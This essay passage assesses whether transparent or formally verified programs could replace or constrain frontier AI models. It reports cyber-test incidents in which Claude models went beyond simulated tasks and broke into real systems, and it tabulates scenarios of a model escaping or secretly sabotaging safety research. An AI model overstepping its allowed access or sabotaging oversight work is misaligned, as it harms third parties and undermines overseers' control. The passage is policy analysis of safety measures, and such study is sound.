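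The results ARIA highlights are early. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. For a demonstration, Dalrymple favored a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. A good precedent is the verified software from an earlier US military program, which withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such a firewall could protect a power grid from AI agents, but it wouldn't make any frontier model safer or replace one.

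### Does the danger come from opaque, general systems?

Recent incidents partly support this premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed one of these four incidents, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts for more.

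A short program with no code for opening a network connection couldn't have broken into anything, and a reader could quickly confirm this, but the program couldn't have attempted the tests either. A correct configuration would also have prevented the four break-ins, without making the models any more readable.

Assurance about frontier models currently rests largely on what they can't do. The main argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from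 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the report itself.

That reassurance will weaken as models improve. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI automates research. It again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

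A spam filter's safety also depends on its limited ability, since it can only label messages. Anyone can see this limit in the filter's code, but Anthropic has to infer a frontier model's limits from tests and observation. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Still, readable code can be dangerous. Segerie and Gédéon warn that a powerful autonomous agent might replace humans whether or not people can see inside it. Narrow programs can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose 100 companies each use a program that may buy up to 1% of a region's diesel. Every program respects its limit, but before a storm they could together buy all of it and leave none for hospital generators. Reviewers can inspect the programs and the connections between them, which is an advantage of Drexler's design over one large agent. But 100 programs form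 4,950 pairs, and proving that each program obeys its own limit doesn't restrict their total purchases, so someone has to think of limiting the total.

### Could transparent systems do enough of the work?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that what makes neural networks special is their ability to learn algorithms, and that once training has found a good one, ordinary software should be able to run it without losing performance. This is trivially true in the sense that a programmer could write out all of a network's arithmetic as code, but that code would be as opaque as the network. Their plan needs code that proof software can handle, and researchers have recovered such programs only from small networks trained on simple tasks such as binary addition.

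They also worry that an AI might need roughly human-level intelligence to rewrite its own knowledge as explicit instructions, since humans are the only species that can do this with much of what they know. By then it might be too late, so they propose having a second AI reverse-engineer the first one's network instead.

Segerie and Gédéon treat the question as open. They ask whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks, could ever beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, or even GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One reason for hope is the amount of labor AI could supply. They estimate that IBM's Watson took about 100 person-years to build, and cite a forecast that copies of a single model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work. Researchers have also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so people can understand at least some of its knowledge.

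Grandmasters who learn a few of AlphaZero's concepts still can't play as well as AlphaZero, and more labor helps build a transparent model only if the builder knows what to write. The constructability prototype made three times as many errors as an ordinary small network when recognizing flowers. Generated models have done much better on tables, formulas and simulated machines. Frontier models' distinctive value is in open-ended work such as software engineering and research, which includes writing transparent programs. At least one frontier model would therefore have to stay in use to write them.

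### Could people check them?

Software can prove that a program never exceeds a maximum dose. Proving that an AI's actions cause no serious harm requires a model of everything those actions might affect, and the world may be too complicated for that. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is really safe with probability at least

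(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, this guarantees a 90% chance of safety over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm. But somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

People are especially hard to model. The proposed solution is to prove safety for every action in a plausible range instead of predicting exactly what people will do. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits or steps into the road. This seems much harder for an AI that negotiates contracts or advises a government. If its world model allowed for everything people might do in response, the verifier would probably reject almost any useful advice.

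Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan that could do harm. The AI's knowledge might also remain inside a network nobody can read.

Some critics doubt the whole idea of a proof about the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when theories of physics change. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This answers Goertzel's point well, and a missing requirement or an overlooked side effect is much more likely to cause failure than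 new physics.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that only proofs can guarantee control. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a system with no proof of safety must have some way to fail, which a powerful AI might find. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

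Segerie and Gédéon ask only for readable code, which they expected to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs. That was reasonable in 2024, but proofs have since become much cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5 now proves properties of short programs for about a dollar each, while human reviewers still miss planted faults in short pieces of code. If the builder might hide a fault on purpose, a proof protects better than human review, at least for requirements that someone can state precisely.

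### Would people use them instead?

Companies already rely on general agents. According to METR (2026), AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies by early 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals and the statement that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business. A company with such commitments is unlikely to switch to narrower programs unless they save money or the law requires it.

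Generated transparent models could save money on some tasks because their code costs almost nothing to run, and Segerie and Gédéon hope they will also need less data and be easier to modify. But the easiest tasks to switch are usually the least dangerous. Suppose that 90% of a company's calls to a frontier model are for routine sorting and carry 1% of the catastrophic risk, while autonomous agents account for the other 99%. Replacing every routine call would then reduce the risk by only 1%.

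Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on regulation. They compare their plan to drug approval, in which a company must show a drug is safe before selling it, except that chips would enforce the rule automatically. Every maker of powerful chips would have to take part. ARIA's retreat from the gatekeeper idea suggests that even a less demanding agreement would be hard to reach in time.

### The builder, leaks and faster progress

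Replacing deployed frontier models would still leave the builder model, which might be as dangerous as any of those replaced. Boxing the builder would help, because one lab can watch it more closely than thousands of customers can watch their agents, and can hold its output until reviewers have finished. But the configuration error that let Claude models reach real systems shows that boxes can fail. Having the builder write audited code adds little risk if the lab already runs such a model, but training a stronger model just for this purpose would create a new danger that the lab has to contain.

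A finished program could also leak. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that a powerful system in plain code would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Thieves can copy a network too, but readable code would be easier to change, and thieves might remove a safety check by deleting one line. Chips that run only approved code would make stolen programs less useful only if the thieves had no other chips.

Success could speed up AI progress as well. Very efficient code might let existing hardware run far more capable systems, or help AI improve itself. Segerie and Gédéon aren't very worried, because they don't expect plain code to become more powerful than deep learning and consider the project a long shot. But plain code can replace frontier models only if it becomes competitive with them, and this risk would become serious at the same point.

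### Three different effects on risk

A transparent program can make a decision in place of a frontier model, as a steel-mill controller does. It can also limit what the model can do, as permission rules do, or merely add a readable part, such as a formula that combines the model's scores.

Constructability and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan aim mainly at removal, while Guaranteed Safe AI mostly sets limits. The ratings below are judgments about how much each effect would help in five scenarios.

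| Scenario | Removing the model | Limiting its actions | Adding a readable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model escapes and attacks other systems | Helps only if no such model runs elsewhere | Helps if every way out passes through the check | May help investigators |
| A model secretly sabotages AI safety research | Little, because the research needs a capable model | Little, because sabotage can look like ordinary work | May expose some sabotage |
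| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Little, because the attacker can use another model | Helps at laboratories and DNA suppliers | Little |
| One hidden fault disables many power grids | Helps if people have checked the replacement | Helps if a limit covers the fault | Helps if operators notice the fault |
| People gradually give AI control of major decisions | Helps if people can still change the programs | Helps if people keep the final say | Little, and may make the change look safer than it is |

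Limits that apply outside the AI can work even if AI companies don't cooperate. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. A DNA synthesis machine that checked every order could stop them whether they had used a commercial model, a stolen one or none at all.

A readable rule that rejects the sequences of known pathogens is easy to write, but it could miss a new design that doesn't match any of them. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore have the machine fill an order only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. The machine would need an accurate model of human biology to check such a proof.
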